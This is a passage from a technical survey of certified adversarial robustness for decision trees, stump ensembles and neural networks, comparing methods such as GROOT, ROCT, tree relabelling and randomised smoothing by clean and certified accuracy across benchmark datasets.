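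Any threshold from 0.4 to just below 0.6 gives one worst-case error. But the unaltered B lies at 0.5, so a threshold of 0.45 classifies it correctly, for a clean accuracy of 100%, while a threshold of 0.55 misclassifies it, for a clean accuracy of 67%. Training that counts only worst-case errors does not distinguish between the two. Adding a split on the second feature would make all three examples robust, because B's range on that feature does not overlap A's or C's.

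### Greedy training

Ordinary tree learners are greedy, meaning that they choose one split at a time and never revise it. A common score for a split is the Gini impurity, which for a group with shares p₀ and p₁ of the two classes is

G = 1 − p₀² − p₁².

Impurity is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mix of two classes. The learner picks the split with the lowest average impurity across its two sides, weighted by size.

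*Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020) introduced GROOT, which computes this score after an attacker has moved the examples near the threshold. Suppose a dataset has ten benign and ten malicious examples. One split puts eight benign and two malicious examples on the left and the rest on the right, for a score of 0.32. If three of the benign examples on the left and three of the malicious ones on the right are within ε of the threshold, the attacker can move all six across it. Each side then has five of each class, and the score rises to 0.5, so the split no longer separates the classes. Another split divides the classes seven to three and three to seven, with no examples within ε of the threshold. Its score is 0.42 with or without the attacker, so GROOT chooses it. Clean accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, while certified accuracy rises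 from 50% to 70%.

When the attacker can move enough examples across the split, the best attack gives both sides the same mix of classes as the whole group. GROOT uses a formula to find the nearest such arrangement, so the time to score a split does not depend on the number of examples. It then sends the moved examples down the branches the attacker chose and repeats the process. The parameter ρ limits the share of examples the attacker can move, which lets the user trade some robustness for clean accuracy.

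TREANT (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) is also greedy, but it directly minimises a loss under attack and includes a rule called attack invariance. According to Vos and Verwer, this rule prevents deeper trees from becoming less robust. In Vos and Verwer's tests, TREANT took about a hundred times as long as GROOT. In 2025, Gerlach and colleagues found that forests of GROOT trees were one of the two best methods relative to training time.

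### Optimal training

Greedy training can fail completely. If examples lie in the four corners of a square and diagonally opposite corners share a class, any single split leaves an even mix on both sides. Two levels of splits would separate the classes perfectly, but a greedy learner finds no useful first split. GROOT and TREANT both failed to find a good tree on such data.

ROCT, the method in Vos and Verwer's 2022 paper, chooses all the splits and leaf labels together. Robust training normally contains two problems, one inside the other: find the tree with the fewest errors after an attacker has found the worst change to each example. For a tree, the second problem is only a check over leaves, since all inputs in a leaf get the same answer. The task becomes a single minimisation:

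minimise the number of examples that can reach at least one leaf with the wrong label.

The unknowns are the feature and threshold of each split and the label of each leaf. Yes-or-no variables record whether each example can go left at each split and whether it can go right. A constraint counts an example as an error if the example can reach a leaf with the wrong label. Vos and Verwer use solvers for either mixed-integer programming, which Tjeng and colleagues used to verify neural networks, or maximum satisfiability, which means satisfying as many logical conditions as possible. The solvers can take exponentially long, but most can stop early and return the best tree found so far. Some versions start from a GROOT tree and try to improve it.

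### GROOT on 14 datasets

In the GROOT paper, Vos and Verwer trained trees of depth 4 on 14 datasets, with ε = 0.1 and five-fold cross-validation. They set ρ to 1 for maximum robustness. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent. For Chen and colleagues' method, it reports the version that tries four arrangements of the examples near a threshold.

| Dataset | Examples | Standard tree | Chen and colleagues | TREANT | GROOT |
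|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 1,372 | 93.0 | 92.9 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Blood transfusion | 748 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 76.2 | 76.9 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 34.1 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Climate model | 540 | 74.8 | 84.4 | 91.5 | 90.2 |
| Cylinder bands | 277 | 60.3 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 72.0 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 |
| Haberman | 306 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 70.6 | 72.2 |
| Ionosphere | 351 | 71.2 | 88.0 | 86.9 | 87.2 |
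| Parkinson's | 195 | 17.4 | 80.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Planning and relaxing | 182 | 46.8 | 65.5 | 70.9 | 67.6 |
| Sonar | 208 | 4.9 | 33.6 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| Spam e-mail | 4,601 | 34.0 | 84.3 | 83.7 | 87.4 |
| Heart scans (SPECTF) | 267 | 74.9 | 75.3 | 71.9 | 75.3 |
| Wine | 6,497 | 50.0 | 63.5 | 67.0 | 68.1 |

GROOT gains 21 points on average over standard trees. Three datasets (Parkinson's, breast cancer and spam) account for 60% of the total gain. Vos and Verwer report clean accuracy only as an average over all datasets, and say that all four methods scored well.

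On the blood-transfusion and Haberman datasets, standard trees did as well as GROOT. Vos and Verwer explain that the useful features have values more than 0.1 apart. This is probably because the features kept their original units. Haberman records breast-cancer patients' age, year of operation and number of affected lymph nodes, all as whole numbers. A standard tree puts its thresholds halfway between neighbouring values, so a change of 0.1 cannot cross them. If so, the standard trees' certified accuracy equals their clean accuracy, and they need no robust training to resist these changes.

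Other results also suggest that the features were left in their original units. Standard trees for diabetes have a certified accuracy of 72.0% in this table, but only 28.6% at ε = 0.09 in the ROCT paper, where every feature runs from 0 to 1. For banknotes, certified accuracy is 93.0% in this table and 49.1% at ε = 0.11 in the ROCT paper. In the original units of the breast-cancer data, a change of 0.1 would cover nearly the whole range of the smoothness measurement but barely change the area of a cell nucleus. A robust tree could then do well by splitting on features with large numeric ranges. The 21-point gain may therefore reflect the units more than the difficulty of robust training.

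### Clean accuracy before and after robust training

*Adversarially Robust Decision Trees Against User-Specified Threat Models*, the master's thesis in which Vos (2020) developed GROOT's precursor, compares clean accuracy directly. In the thesis, the attacker's limits differ from feature to feature, so no single ε describes them. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. The last column shows how much clean accuracy Vos's method loses, in percentage points.

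| Dataset | Standard tree | TREANT | Vos's method | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 84.3, 79.1 | 80.1, 80.1 | 84.1, 84.0 | 0.2 |
| RNA | 74.1, 3.7 | out of memory | 66.7, 66.7 | 7.4 |
| Credit default | 81.7, 75.9 | 79.9, 79.9 | 81.4, 81.4 | 0.3 |
| Diabetes | 61.0, 49.4 | 64.9, 64.9 | 70.1, 59.7 | −9.1 |
| IJCNN (competition data) | 90.4, 90.4 | out of memory | 90.4, 90.4 | 0.0 |
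| Ionosphere | 77.8, 58.3 | 77.8, 44.4 | 75.0, 72.2 | 2.8 |
| Spam e-mail | 77.7, 77.7 | 86.1, 86.1 | 83.5, 83.5 | −5.8 |
| Wine | 67.2, 59.7 | 69.4, 69.4 | 69.7, 69.5 | −2.5 |

The negative losses are poor evidence that robust training improves accuracy. Vos chose the settings of every tree, including the standard ones, by certified accuracy on validation data, so the standard trees may be less accurate than they could have been. The test sets are also small, at a tenth of the data. The 9.1-point gain on diabetes is a difference of seven patients out of 77, and the 2.8-point loss on ionosphere is a difference of one example out of 36.

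As with boosted stumps, the largest loss is on the RNA table. The robust tree there never correctly identifies a member of the smaller class, and its accuracy is the same with and without an attack, so it almost certainly gives the same answer for every input. In a companion experiment, where the attacker could alter only one class, the same selection rule picked a standard tree with a clean accuracy of 80.5%. Always giving that one answer is 13.8 points less accurate than this standard tree, compared with 7.4 points in the main experiment.

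*Adversarially Robust Decision Tree Relabeling* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) provides better evidence, using a method that keeps a trained tree's splits and changes only its leaf labels. If perturbations can move two examples of different classes into the same leaf, the tree cannot classify both robustly. The method finds the smallest set of examples whose removal eliminates all such conflicts, then labels the leaves to classify the rest robustly. This gives the highest certified training accuracy possible with those splits, in polynomial time.

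The table compares depth-5 trees before and after relabelling, again with five-fold cross-validation. Every feature ranges from 0 to 1. The last column gives the certified accuracy of GROOT trees after the same relabelling. All accuracies and shares are in per cent.

| Dataset | ε | Largest class | Clean accuracy | Loss (points) | Certified accuracy | GROOT, relabelled: certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
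| Banknotes | 0.05 | 56 | 96.7 → 94.8 | 1.9 | 73.4 → 82.3 | 82.4 |
| Breast cancer (9 features) | 0.1 | 65 | 96.9 → 95.8 | 1.1 | 87.4 → 90.3 | 92.2 |
| Breast cancer (30 features) | 0.05 | 63 | 93.0 → 91.2 | 1.8 | 61.7 → 81.0 | 84.7 |
| Sonar | 0.05 | 53 | 74.0 → 71.6 | 2.4 | 48.2 → 57.3 | 60.6 |
| Ionosphere | 0.05 | 64 | 88.3 → 85.7 | 2.6 | 68.9 → 79.2 | 88.9 |
| Parkinson's | 0.05 | 75 | 87.2 → 85.1 | 2.1 | 51.3 → 75.9 | 79.0 |
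| Diabetes | 0.01 | 65 | 73.7 → 73.8 | −0.1 | 70.8 → 71.2 | 71.2 |
| Biodegradable chemicals | 0.05 | 66 | 81.9 → 66.1 | 15.8 | 29.2 → 66.1 | 73.6 |
| Heart scans (SPECTF) | 0.005 | 73 | 84.0 → 84.0 | 0.0 | 84.0 → 84.0 | 83.1 |
| Wine | 0.025 | 63 | 69.6 → 68.6 | 1.0 | 52.6 → 61.0 | 61.8 |

The typical loss is about two points, which for most datasets is small compared with the variation between the five runs. But clean accuracy fell on eight of the nine datasets where it changed. If losses and gains were equally likely, at least eight losses out of nine would occur about one time in fifty.

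The 15.8-point loss on the chemicals dataset has the same cause as the loss on the RNA dataset. After relabelling, clean and certified accuracy are both 66.1%, the share of the largest class, so the tree appears to predict that class for every input. A constant prediction is not necessary at ε = 0.05, since a relabelled GROOT tree has a certified accuracy of 73.6%. Its clean accuracy is at least that high, so it loses at most 8.3 points. The original tree's splits were so easy to cross that no labelling could make them robust.

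The same reasoning gives an upper bound on the accuracy that relabelled GROOT trees lose on the other datasets, for which the paper reports no clean accuracy. On ionosphere, their certified accuracy of 88.9% is higher than the standard tree's clean accuracy of 88.3%, so they lose nothing. They lose at most 0.9 points on the heart scans and 2.5 on diabetes. The bound for banknotes is 14.3 points, which is too loose to be useful.

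### ROCT on eight datasets

Vos and Verwer gave each method 30 minutes to train and chose the tree depth by cross-validation. They tested three values of ε per dataset, selected using a bound on the accuracy any classifier could achieve. The table lists certified accuracy (%) on the fifth of the data held out for testing. Accuracies are in the same order as the values of ε. ROCT here is the mixed-integer version that starts from a GROOT tree.

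| Dataset | ε | Largest class | Standard tree | GROOT | ROCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 0.07, 0.09, 0.11 | 55.5 | 66.5, 58.9, 49.1 | 77.5, 68.4, 64.0 | 82.2, 72.0, 62.9 |
| Blood transfusion | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 76.2 | 68.7, 64.7, 62.7 | 72.0, 72.7, 76.7 | 74.7, 76.7, 76.7 |
| Breast cancer | 0.28, 0.39, 0.45 | 65.0 | 9.5, 7.3, 7.3 | 86.9, 81.8, 77.4 | 86.9, 81.8, 77.4 |
| Cylinder bands | 0.23, 0.28, 0.45 | 64.3 | 0, 0, 0 | 73.2, 64.3, 64.3 | 71.4, 75.0, 64.3 |
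| Diabetes | 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 | 65.1 | 45.5, 36.4, 28.6 | 64.9, 64.9, 64.9 | 64.9, 64.9, 64.9 |
| Haberman | 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 | 73.5 | 72.6, 72.6, 67.7 | 72.6, 74.2, 74.2 | 74.2, 74.2, 74.2 |
| Ionosphere | 0.2, 0.28, 0.36 | 64.1 | 31.0, 16.9, 4.2 | 84.5, 84.5, 77.5 | 84.5, 84.5, 77.5 |
| Wine | 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 63.3 | 60.2, 54.1, 47.2 | 68.0, 66.2, 65.9 | 67.4, 66.2, 65.9 |

Over all 24 combinations, ROCT averages 73.5%, GROOT 72.6%, TREANT 69.2% and standard trees 38.8%. TREANT often ran out of time, and Vos and Verwer then used a constant prediction instead, which lowered its average. ROCT's 0.9-point advantage over GROOT is smaller than the standard error of either average.

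The solvers had little room to improve. In a separate test with two hours of training, the satisfiability solver proved that its trees of depth 2 were optimal on six datasets, which the paper does not name. For some datasets it proved optimality up to depth 4. GROOT's certified accuracy on the training data was within 5% of the solver's in most cases, and about 87% of the solver's in the worst case.

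### Whether better optimisation reduces the loss

The ROCT paper reports no clean accuracies, so it cannot directly show whether optimal training reduces the clean-accuracy loss. There is little reason to expect that it does, because ROCT's objective counts only worst-case errors. A higher certified accuracy raises the minimum possible clean accuracy, but the solver may return any of the trees with the same number of worst-case errors, regardless of their clean accuracy.

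On the diabetes dataset, GROOT and ROCT both have a certified accuracy of 64.9% at every ε. That is 100 of the 154 test patients, which matches the share of the largest class, so their trees probably give every patient the same answer and have a clean accuracy of 64.9% too. At an ε of 0.05, the single stump from Andriushchenko and Hein's experiment had a certified accuracy of 68.2% and a clean accuracy of 72.7%. The comparison is rough because the test patients differ, but the stump's certified accuracy is higher by only five patients, while its clean accuracy is higher by 12. When trees have nearly equal certified accuracy, choosing the one with the higher clean accuracy might preserve more clean accuracy than using a better solver would.

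The tables show the effect of exact optimisation on clean accuracy only for relabelling, where it usually increased the loss of clean accuracy. That result is for standard splits. With splits chosen for robustness, a tree can reach high certified accuracy without losing clean accuracy, as on ionosphere.

### Whether shallow trees have little accuracy to lose

A tree that always predicts the largest class is robust at any ε, and its accuracy is that class's share of the data. A robust tree therefore never needs to lose more than the gap between the standard tree's clean accuracy and that share. This gap is about 7 points on the wine dataset and about 9 on diabetes. If the GROOT paper's scores for Haberman's dataset are in effect clean accuracies, the standard tree there is slightly less accurate than a constant prediction, so robustness need not reduce accuracy at all.

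Some losses are small even where the standard tree is much more accurate than a constant answer. On banknotes, the standard tree is 41 points better than a constant answer, yet relabelling lowers its accuracy by only 1.9 points. On ionosphere, the difference is 24 points, and ROCT still certifies 84.5% of examples at ε = 0.2. Its standard accuracy is therefore at most about 4 points below the 88.3% of the standard tree in the relabelling paper, although the test examples differ. The classes in ionosphere must be far enough apart for a few well-placed splits to separate most examples. Relabelling did not reduce accuracy on the diabetes and heart-scan tables, which also had the two smallest values of ε.

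Relabelling can reduce accuracy more for models that start out more accurate. On the banknotes dataset, it lowers a boosted ensemble's clean accuracy from 99.1% to 94.1%, about the same as the relabelled single tree's 94.8%. The ensemble loses 5.0 points and the tree 1.9, mostly because the ensemble started higher.

Vos's thesis also varied tree depth on ionosphere, with an attacker who could alter examples from only one class. At depth 2, raising ρ from 0 to 1 reduced clean accuracy from 85.7% to 77.1%. At depth 5, clean accuracy stayed at 91.4%, while certified accuracy rose from 71.4% to 80.0%. The loss at depth 2 is only three of 35 examples, but it goes against the idea that the shallowest trees lose the least accuracy.

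The comparison can also mislead in the other direction when trees are very deep. When Vos and Verwer let trees grow without a depth limit on the diabetes dataset, relabelling could raise their clean accuracy because it removed small regions that fitted noise. Ordinary pruning, which merges leaves that add little accuracy, raised it further. A robust tree may therefore seem to lose no accuracy compared with an unpruned tree, yet still be less accurate than a pruned one.

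## Stump ensembles certified by adding noise

The robust stumps and trees described so far resist changes in the l-infinity norm, which limits each feature separately. The l1 and l2 norms limit the total change. The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all features, and the l2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Changing one feature more then leaves less change for the others, so the worst case for a stump ensemble can no longer be found one feature at a time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, proved that exact verification is NP-complete under these norms, and they certified their own robust stumps with a faster bound. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, avoid searching for the worst case by adding noise to the input and certifying the majority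 vote.

### A majority vote under noise

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from any base classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier is most likely to give when random noise is added to the input. Let p be the probability of that class. A small change to the input shifts the distribution of the noisy copies only slightly, so p can fall only slightly, and the answer stays the same as long as p remains above one half.

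For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every feature, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best guarantee that p alone allows. The answer cannot change within an l2 radius of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of standard normal draws fall. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.32. If p rises to 0.99, the radius grows to 0.58. With more than two classes, the formula in *Position* (2025) also uses the probability of the runner-up, p₂, and the radius becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)). Uniform noise between −λ and λ on every feature gives an l1 radius of 2λ(p − ½), which can never exceed λ.

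A made-up classifier with one feature shows the effect of more noise. It answers B in a narrow strip from 0.55 to 0.57 and A everywhere else. An input at 0.50 is 0.05 away from the strip. With σ = 0.02, 99.4% of its noisy copies get the answer A, and the certified radius is 0.05. With σ = 0.2, the share falls to 96.2%, but the radius grows to 0.35 because the strip is too narrow to affect the majority. An input at 0.56, in the middle of the strip, gets the answer A at both noise levels. Smoothing has therefore removed an error if the strip came from overfitting, or introduced one if B is the right answer there. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) lists several studies that find such a trade-off between robustness and accuracy for smoothed models in general.

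For most base classifiers, nobody can compute p exactly. The usual procedure classifies about 100,000 noisy copies of each input and uses a lower confidence bound on p, so the certificate holds with only, say, 99.9% confidence. If the copies don't establish a majority, the procedure abstains. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, the bound on p is 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.8σ.

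### Computing the vote exactly

Horváth and colleagues' method needs no sampling because each stump depends on one feature and the noise is independent across features. The made-up ensemble below has three stumps, each with outputs between 0 and 1. It predicts class 1 if the average output is above 0.5, which means a total above 1.5.

| Stump | Feature | Threshold | Output below | Output above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
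| A | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| B | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The input has the values 0.6 and 0.7, belongs to class 1, and gets Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2.

The first step merges the stumps on each feature. A and B together give 0.6 when feature 1 is below 0.4, 1.1 between 0.4 and 0.7, and 1.6 above 0.7. Under the normal distribution, the noisy value falls in these ranges with probabilities of 15.9%, 53.3% and 30.9%. C gives 0.2 with probability 15.9% and 0.7 with probability 84.1%.

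The second step adds one feature at a time and keeps a running table of the probability of each total. A total of 1.3, for instance, can come from 0.6 + 0.7 or from 1.1 + 0.2, so its probability is 0.159 × 0.841 + 0.533 × 0.159 = 21.8%. The full table is:

| Total | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2.5% | 21.8% | 49.7% | 26.0% |

The last two totals are above 1.5, so p is 75.7% and the certified radius is 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.14.

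The method uses dynamic programming, with a table that stores totals of the stumps' outputs rather than every combination of them. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, but the number of totals stays manageable because the method rounds each stump's output to a multiple of 0.01. Certifying about 2,000 images of the digits 2 and 6 with over 500 stumps took 1.2 seconds.

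Although p is exact, the radius is still a lower bound. The formula assumes the worst base classifier that could produce the same p, so the actual ensemble may resist larger changes. In the terms used for other verifiers, this is bound-based verification.

Calculating the probabilities exactly helps most at large radii. For the digits 1 and 5 with σ = 0.5, sampling 100,000 copies certified 78.1% of test images at an l2 radius of 1.5 and none at 2.0. For the same ensemble, the exact calculation certified 79.0% and 65.3% at those radii. Sampling too few copies also reduces clean accuracy, because the procedure abstains more often. With uniform noise and only 100 copies, clean accuracy on these digits was 93.0%, compared with 96.6% for the exact calculation.

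### Training stumps for noisy inputs

The base classifier must be accurate on noisy inputs, so training takes the noise into account. If noise puts an example below a stump's threshold 30% of the time, the example counts as 0.3 of an example on the left and 0.7 on the right. Each side outputs the weighted share of its examples that belong to class 1. The simplest ensemble has one stump per feature, each trained independently. For tabular data, a boosted version adds stumps that correct the score at the level needed for a certificate. For images, boosting trains 20 ensembles, each giving more weight to examples that the previous ones could not certify, and combines them by weighted vote.

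Training the ensemble on unaltered data instead of noisy inputs can greatly reduce clean accuracy. On the breast-cancer table with σ = 1, an ensemble trained on noisy inputs classified every test patient correctly under smoothing, while one trained on unaltered data classified only 26.3% correctly.

### Clean and certified accuracy on five tasks

The table compares the boosted version with a standard model and with the earlier robust stumps from Wang and colleagues. Feature values range from 0 to 1. For the robust models, each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. The last two columns show the loss in clean accuracy in percentage points.

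| Task | Norm, radius | Noise | Standard: clean | Earlier robust stumps | Smoothed stumps | Loss: earlier | Loss: smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | l1, 1.0 | λ = 2 | 99.3 | 98.5, 64.2 | 100.0, 83.9 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| Diabetes | l1, 0.05 | λ = 0.28 | 74.7 | 72.7, 68.2 | 77.9, 72.1 | 2.0 | −3.2 |
| Digits 1 and 5 | l1, 1.0 | λ = 4 | 99.1 | 95.5, 83.8 | 99.3, 98.1 | 3.6 | −0.2 |
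| Digits 2 and 6 | l1, 1.0 | λ = 4 | 96.0 | 92.3, 66.5 | 96.6, 94.1 | 3.7 | −0.6 |
| Sandals and sneakers | l1, 0.5 | λ = 4 | 95.0 | 87.6, 67.8 | 87.2, 84.2 | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| Breast cancer | l2, 0.7 | σ = 0.25 | 99.3 | 91.2, 60.6 | 100.0, 82.5 | 8.1 | −0.7 |
| Diabetes | l2, 0.05 | σ = 0.15 | 74.7 | no result | 79.9, 71.4 | – | −5.2 |
| Digits 1 and 5 | l2, 0.8 | σ = 0.25 | 99.1 | 95.6, 63.4 | 99.2, 96.3 | 3.5 | −0.1 |
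| Digits 2 and 6 | l2, 0.8 | σ = 0.25 | 96.0 | 86.3, 23.0 | 96.3, 89.6 | 9.7 | −0.3 |
| Sandals and sneakers | l2, 0.4 | σ = 0.25 | 95.0 | 75.5, 51.5 | 91.0, 84.5 | 19.5 | 4.0 |

The earlier robust stumps lose clean accuracy on every dataset, while the smoothed stumps lose it only on the shoe dataset. Most of the earlier losses therefore come from the choice of method.

However, the standard models for the images are weak. Andriushchenko and Hein's standard boosted stumps correctly classified 97.6% of the same shoe images, 98.3% of the digits 2 and 6, and 99.5% of the digits 1 and 5. Compared with these, the smoothed stumps lose 10.4 points (l1) and 6.6 points (l2) on the shoes, and 1.7 points (l1) and 2.0 points (l2) on the digits 2 and 6. These four losses exceed sampling noise, but the loss on the digits 1 and 5, at most 0.3 points, does not.

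The gains on the tables are too small to mean much. On the breast-cancer table, the standard model misclassifies one of 137 patients and the smoothed model none. The diabetes gains are five and eight patients out of 154. The single split into training and test data also seems to have been lucky. When Horváth and colleagues repeated the experiment with five-fold cross-validation for the independently trained stumps, clean accuracy fell from 100% to 95.2% (l1) and 93.3% (l2) on the breast-cancer table, and from 76.0% (l1) and 77.3% (l2) to 73.7% and 72.7% on the diabetes table. There is no cross-validated standard model for comparison.

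### More noise without less accuracy

The next table gives the certified accuracy of independently trained stumps on the digits 2 and 6 at different noise levels. The column for radius 0 gives clean accuracy. Radii are in the l1 norm for uniform noise and the l2 norm for Gaussian noise.

| Noise | Radius 0 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, λ = 1 | 96.2 | 66.2 | 0 | 0 |
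| Uniform, λ = 4 | 96.3 | 93.9 | 88.7 | 76.0 |
| Uniform, λ = 16 | 96.2 | 95.0 | 93.2 | 90.6 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.25 | 96.3 | 86.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 95.5 | 79.2 | 40.3 | 5.4 |
| Gaussian, σ = 8 | 74.3 | 53.2 | 46.6 | 30.3 |

Gaussian noise eventually blurs the decision, but uniform noise 32 times as wide as the pixel range leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged. Horváth and colleagues attribute this to training, which places many thresholds outside the range of the data. For example, with λ = 2 and a threshold of 2, noise turns a black pixel at 0 into a value between −2 and 2, which never exceeds the threshold. A white pixel at 1 becomes a value between −1 and 3, which exceeds the threshold a quarter of the time. The two pixels therefore remain perfectly distinguishable under noise, and changing a pixel by 0.1 changes the probability of exceeding the threshold by at most 0.025.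 Without noise, the stump is useless because every pixel is below the threshold.

This works only up to a point. For the digits 1 and 5, clean accuracy fell from 97.0% at λ = 8 to 90.4% at λ = 16.

On the shoe images, clean accuracy stayed between 83.5% and 85.8% for every λ from 0.5 to 16, so heavier noise did not cause the loss there. A more likely cause is the simple ensemble, which trains one stump per pixel independently. With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25, boosting raised clean accuracy from 86.8% to 91.0% and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.4 from 81.2% to 84.5%.

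### Why these radii are not comparable with l-infinity radii

If each of d features moves by ε, the change has an l2 norm of ε√d and an l1 norm of εd. For a general lp norm, the factor is d^(1/p), which appears in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020). To cover the l-infinity ball of radius ε, an l2 certificate must therefore reach a radius of ε√d, and an l1 certificate must reach εd. This means that an l2 certificate of radius r guarantees robustness only when each feature moves by at most r/√d, and an l1 certificate of radius r only when each moves by at most r/d.

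| | Diabetes (8 features) | Digits 2 and 6 (784 features) |
|---|---|---|
| ε in the l-infinity experiments | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| l2 radius needed to cover it | 0.14 | 8.4 |
| l1 radius needed to cover it | 0.4 | 235 |
| ε guaranteed by the l2 certificates above | 0.018 | 0.029 |
| ε guaranteed by the l1 certificates above | 0.006 | 0.0013 |

On the diabetes table, the radius is 0.05 in all three norms, but the l-infinity certificate is much stronger. It covers every change that the other two cover, and the l2 ball has only 1.6% of the l-infinity ball's volume, while the l1 ball has 1/40,320. So the smoothed stumps' good clean accuracy on this table is not evidence that smoothing loses less accuracy than robust boosting against l-infinity changes.

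On the digits, neither certificate implies the other. Changing one pixel by 0.7 is within an l2 radius of 0.8 but outside an l-infinity radius of 0.3. Changing every pixel by 0.05 is well within that l-infinity radius, but its l2 norm is 1.4, which exceeds the l2 radius. The same conversion between norms applies to l2 certificates for neural networks that are based on a bound on how fast the output can change.

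A better formula would not close this gap for smoothing. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang and Duan, 2020) shows that when the number of features d is large, methods that use only the class probabilities under noise cannot give useful l-infinity certificates beyond the order of 1/√d. For 784 features, 1/√d is 0.036.

### Certificates for categorical features

Many tables also contain categorical features, such as a person's occupation, which cannot change by a small amount. Horváth and colleagues limit how many of these features an attacker can change, and combine this limit with an l1 or l2 radius for the numerical features.

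Each categorical feature gets a stump with one output per category. Suppose the small ensemble above gains such a stump, which outputs 0.8 for the input's category and 0.3 for the least favourable one. With four stumps, class 1 needs a total above 2. The four totals rise by 0.8 to 1.6, 2.1, 2.6 and 3.1, so p is 97.5% and the radius is 0.39. If the attacker can replace the category, each total falls by 0.5, p drops to 75.7% and the radius shrinks to 0.14. With several categorical features, the method computes the largest possible drop for each, then subtracts as many of the largest drops as the attacker is allowed replacements. The method adds no noise to the categorical features, and the worst case it computes for them is exact.

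The main experiments use Adult, a census dataset for predicting whether a person earns over $50,000, and a dataset of credit risks. Numerical features are measured in standard deviations, and σ is 0.25. Because one class is much larger than the other, the entries are balanced certified accuracies, which average the accuracies for the two classes. Each cell gives Adult first and credit second.

| Features used | Categories replaced | l2 radius 0 | l2 radius 0.5 | l2 radius 1.0 |
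|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical only | – | 74.9, 56.1 | 42.4, 33.3 | 14.5, 9.7 |
| Both | 0 | 77.5, 74.1 | 68.1, 67.3 | 48.7, 57.1 |
| Both | 1 | 66.0, 52.7 | 53.9, 41.7 | 34.3, 37.1 |
| Both | 2 | 51.4, 29.3 | 37.5, 23.8 | 21.5, 16.8 |

Categorical features raise clean accuracy and also improve robustness to numerical changes, because those changes don't affect the categories. But replacing a single category lowers accuracy by 11.5 points on Adult and 21.4 on credit, even with no numerical change. The credit results depend heavily on how the data is split, and balanced clean accuracy was 65.3% in cross-validation rather than 74.1%.

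Horváth and colleagues report no standard model for either table, or for the mammography, bank-marketing, spam and mushroom tables they also tested, so the loss in clean accuracy on these is unknown. It may be large on Adult, where the smoothed stumps' ordinary clean accuracy in cross-validation was 70.0%. Always predicting the larger class would give roughly 75%, and Gerlach and colleagues' standard random forests reached 85%. But the stumps' balanced accuracy was 77.9%, so they do better on the smaller class than a constant prediction would. A fair comparison would need a standard model's balanced accuracy.

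Any loss of accuracy is partly deliberate, because the categorical stumps can output only 0.375 or 0.625 to limit the damage from replacing a category. Horváth and colleagues report that unrestricted outputs slightly improved clean accuracy but made worst-case performance much worse.

### Smoothing on tables since 2022

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to the categories as well, by replacing them at random, and derives one certificate for both kinds of change. The method works for any base classifier but needs sampling. It was tested on Adult with a linear classifier, mainly to check that it works on mixed tables. It certified over 30% of examples up to an l2 radius of 1.9 with no category replaced, but none beyond 0.75 with two replaced. The paper reports only certified accuracy for this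 test, so we can't tell how much smoothing reduces clean accuracy.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to tables of network traffic and includes tests with XGBoost and LightGBM. When trained without noise, these tree ensembles were unstable on noisy inputs, and their certified accuracy depended mostly on how often the smoothed classifier abstained. Horváth and colleagues' stumps had the same problem on the breast-cancer table when trained without noise, even though their exact method never abstains.

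## Neural networks on digits, clothing and sensor readings

A tree compares one feature with one threshold at a time, which makes exact or nearly exact certificates practical to compute for many of the models described so far. A neural network mixes all its inputs in every layer, so its certificates usually rely on bounds. Researchers have tested two kinds of bound on several small datasets. One encloses the network's possible outputs in a convex region, and the other limits how fast the output can change.

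### Bounding the worst output with convex regions

Each layer of a typical network computes weighted sums of its inputs and then replaces negative values with zero, a function called ReLU. When the network's input can lie anywhere in the l-infinity ball, the possible output scores form a complicated set. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, enclose this set in a larger convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. If no point in the larger set gives a wrong class the highest score, no point in the true set does either.

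The enlargement happens unit by unit. Suppose a unit's input a always lies between a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit u. If both limits have the same sign, ReLU is a straight line over the whole range and needs no approximation. If ℓ is negative and u is positive, the graph of ReLU bends at zero. The method replaces the bent line with the triangle that has it as two of its sides. The unit's output z can then take any value that satisfies

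z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, and z ≤ u(a − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

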